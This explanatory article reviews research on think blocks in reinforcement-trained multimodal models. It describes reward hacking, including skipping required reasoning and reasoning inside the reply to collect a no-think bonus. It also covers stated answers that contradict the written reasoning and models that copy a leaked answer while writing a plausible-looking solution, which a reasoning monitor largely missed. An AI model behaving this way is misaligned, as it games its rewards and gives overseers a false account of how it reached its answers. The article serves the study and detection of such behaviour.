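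Some of the harm occurs only when the model is used. Models trained to think scored higher on spatial questions and puzzles when Li and colleagues gave them an empty think block at test time, but they still scored well below the models trained to answer directly.

The think block and the answer also sometimes disagreed, and a response with this mismatch would still receive the full format reward. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the answer implied by each think block and compare it with the one in the answer tags. Mismatches were more common on puzzles than in image classification. In mismatched responses, the tagged answer was correct much more often than the one implied by the think block, so the model can't simply have been reporting the conclusion of its written reasoning.

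These results may not apply to larger models or longer reasoning. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and responses in the mathematics runs were limited to 512 tokens. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) nevertheless uses the method by default to train models to identify plants and animals. The method raised a 3B model's accuracy on plants at the most specific taxonomic level from 39.7% to 44.4%, but the paper doesn't compare it with a version that includes thinking.

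### A phone agent that needs its thoughts

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not?*, got the opposite result when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to operate a phone from screenshots. Removing the thoughts from the fine-tuning examples lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.39. With GRPO, removing the think format lowered it from 0.74 to 0.58.

The thoughts were short. After GRPO, responses averaged 88 tokens per step with thinking and 29 without. The thoughts probably helped more than those in Li and colleagues' experiments because the phone dataset includes written thoughts for each action, which the model could imitate, whereas Li and colleagues gave their models no examples of reasoning. Using a phone also takes several steps, so writing down what the next one is for may help.

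The accuracy figures appear to count only whether the model chose the right type of action. When Wang, Lin and colleagues also required the right details, such as where to tap, the fine-tuned models scored about the same with thoughts (0.12) as without (0.11). The paper doesn't include the corresponding figure for GRPO without thinking. The thoughts may therefore have helped the model choose the type of action more than the details.

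### When an empty think block is sensible

An empty think block is a reasonable choice if the developer allows it and the model can answer about as well without writing anything first. It is a hack if the reward was meant to require reasoning, as in the nine-token collapse, or if the model gets a bonus for not thinking and then reasons in its reply. The tags look the same in all these cases, so distinguishing the cases requires knowing what the developer intended, how accurate direct answers are, and what follows the closing tag. *When2Think* (2026), another method for hybrid models, defines its non-thinking mode only as bypassing the dedicated reasoning block, which leaves open whether the model reasons in its reply.

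Wang, Lin and colleagues trained their models to choose when to leave the thinking block empty. During fine-tuning, they replaced half of the thoughts with two line breaks, a step they call thought dropout. They then used GRPO to train the model to skip thinking when doing so increased its reward. An empty block still follows the format, so skipping didn't reduce the format reward.

On the phone task, the 3B model chose the right type of action 75% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary GRPO, and its average output for a whole task fell from 3,664 tokens to 922. On CLEVR, a test of counting objects in images, accuracy rose from 93.5% to 98.5% and responses shrank from 227 tokens to 28. The phone result is better evidence that skipping does no harm, because both versions of the phone model had a fine-tuning stage. On CLEVR, only the thought-dropout model appears to have had one, which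 could explain its higher accuracy.

Prompting the model to skip thinking on easy questions didn't work. It left the thinking block empty only twice on a set of geometry problems and never on the phone task, so a bonus for skipping would almost never have been given. *When2Think* avoids this problem by forcing half of its training responses to start with an empty thinking block.

Li and colleagues also let their models choose between thinking and answering directly, with the same format reward for both. Each model came to use a single approach throughout a task. On mathematics, the 2B model stopped thinking and the 7B model always thought, which was the approach that worked best for each on MathVista. This suggests that whether an empty block makes sense depends on the model as well as the task. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) reports a related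 result in a toy environment without language. A pretrained agent that could take thinking steps learned fastest, while agents without pretraining couldn't learn the task with or without thinking steps. Thinking may help only once a model has learned something useful to do with it.

*Jigsaw-R1* notes that written reasoning is also valued for safety and transparency, so a developer might keep it even where direct answers are slightly more accurate. Keeping it for those reasons is worthwhile only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

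### Cutting the reasoning short

One way to investigate this is to interrupt the model. If it can already give the rewarded answer after a tenth of its reasoning, the other nine tenths weren't necessary. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this idea into a test called TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. It works as follows:

1. Cut the think block at several points along its length.
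2. At each cut, add a closing think tag and an opening answer tag, which forces the model to answer.
3. Find the average reward at each cut. For mathematics, this means sampling five answers.
4. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

Here is a made-up example with two responses that both end in a rewarded answer:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
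|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the model needs | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning it doesn't need | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

A tag check would treat these responses the same way. TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the same model's average before reinforcement learning.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues tried TRACE on models they had trained to exploit planted loopholes. In one loophole, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The model learned to copy it while writing what looked like an ordinary solution. For a 3B model trained this way, TRACE's F1 score at detecting the copied answers came close to 1.0, while the score of a 72B model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On programming tasks with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored 0.6 and a 32B monitor scored less than 0.1.

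A high TRACE score doesn't prove cheating. The model may find the question easy, or keep writing after it has settled on an answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn that the test is less informative when a model can guess or solve the task in one step. They saw models rely less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and knights-and-knaves puzzles, which Logic-RL also used. They also expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach models to hide their shortcuts from the test.

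TRACE can't assess an empty think block, because there is nothing to cut. In one of the programming experiments, a 1.5B model stopped writing any reasoning, so Wang, Joshi and colleagues had to leave it out. When reasoning leaks into the reply, a researcher could cut the reply instead. If a model in no-think mode did badly when forced to answer immediately but well after several thousand tokens of its reply, it would be reasoning in the reply.
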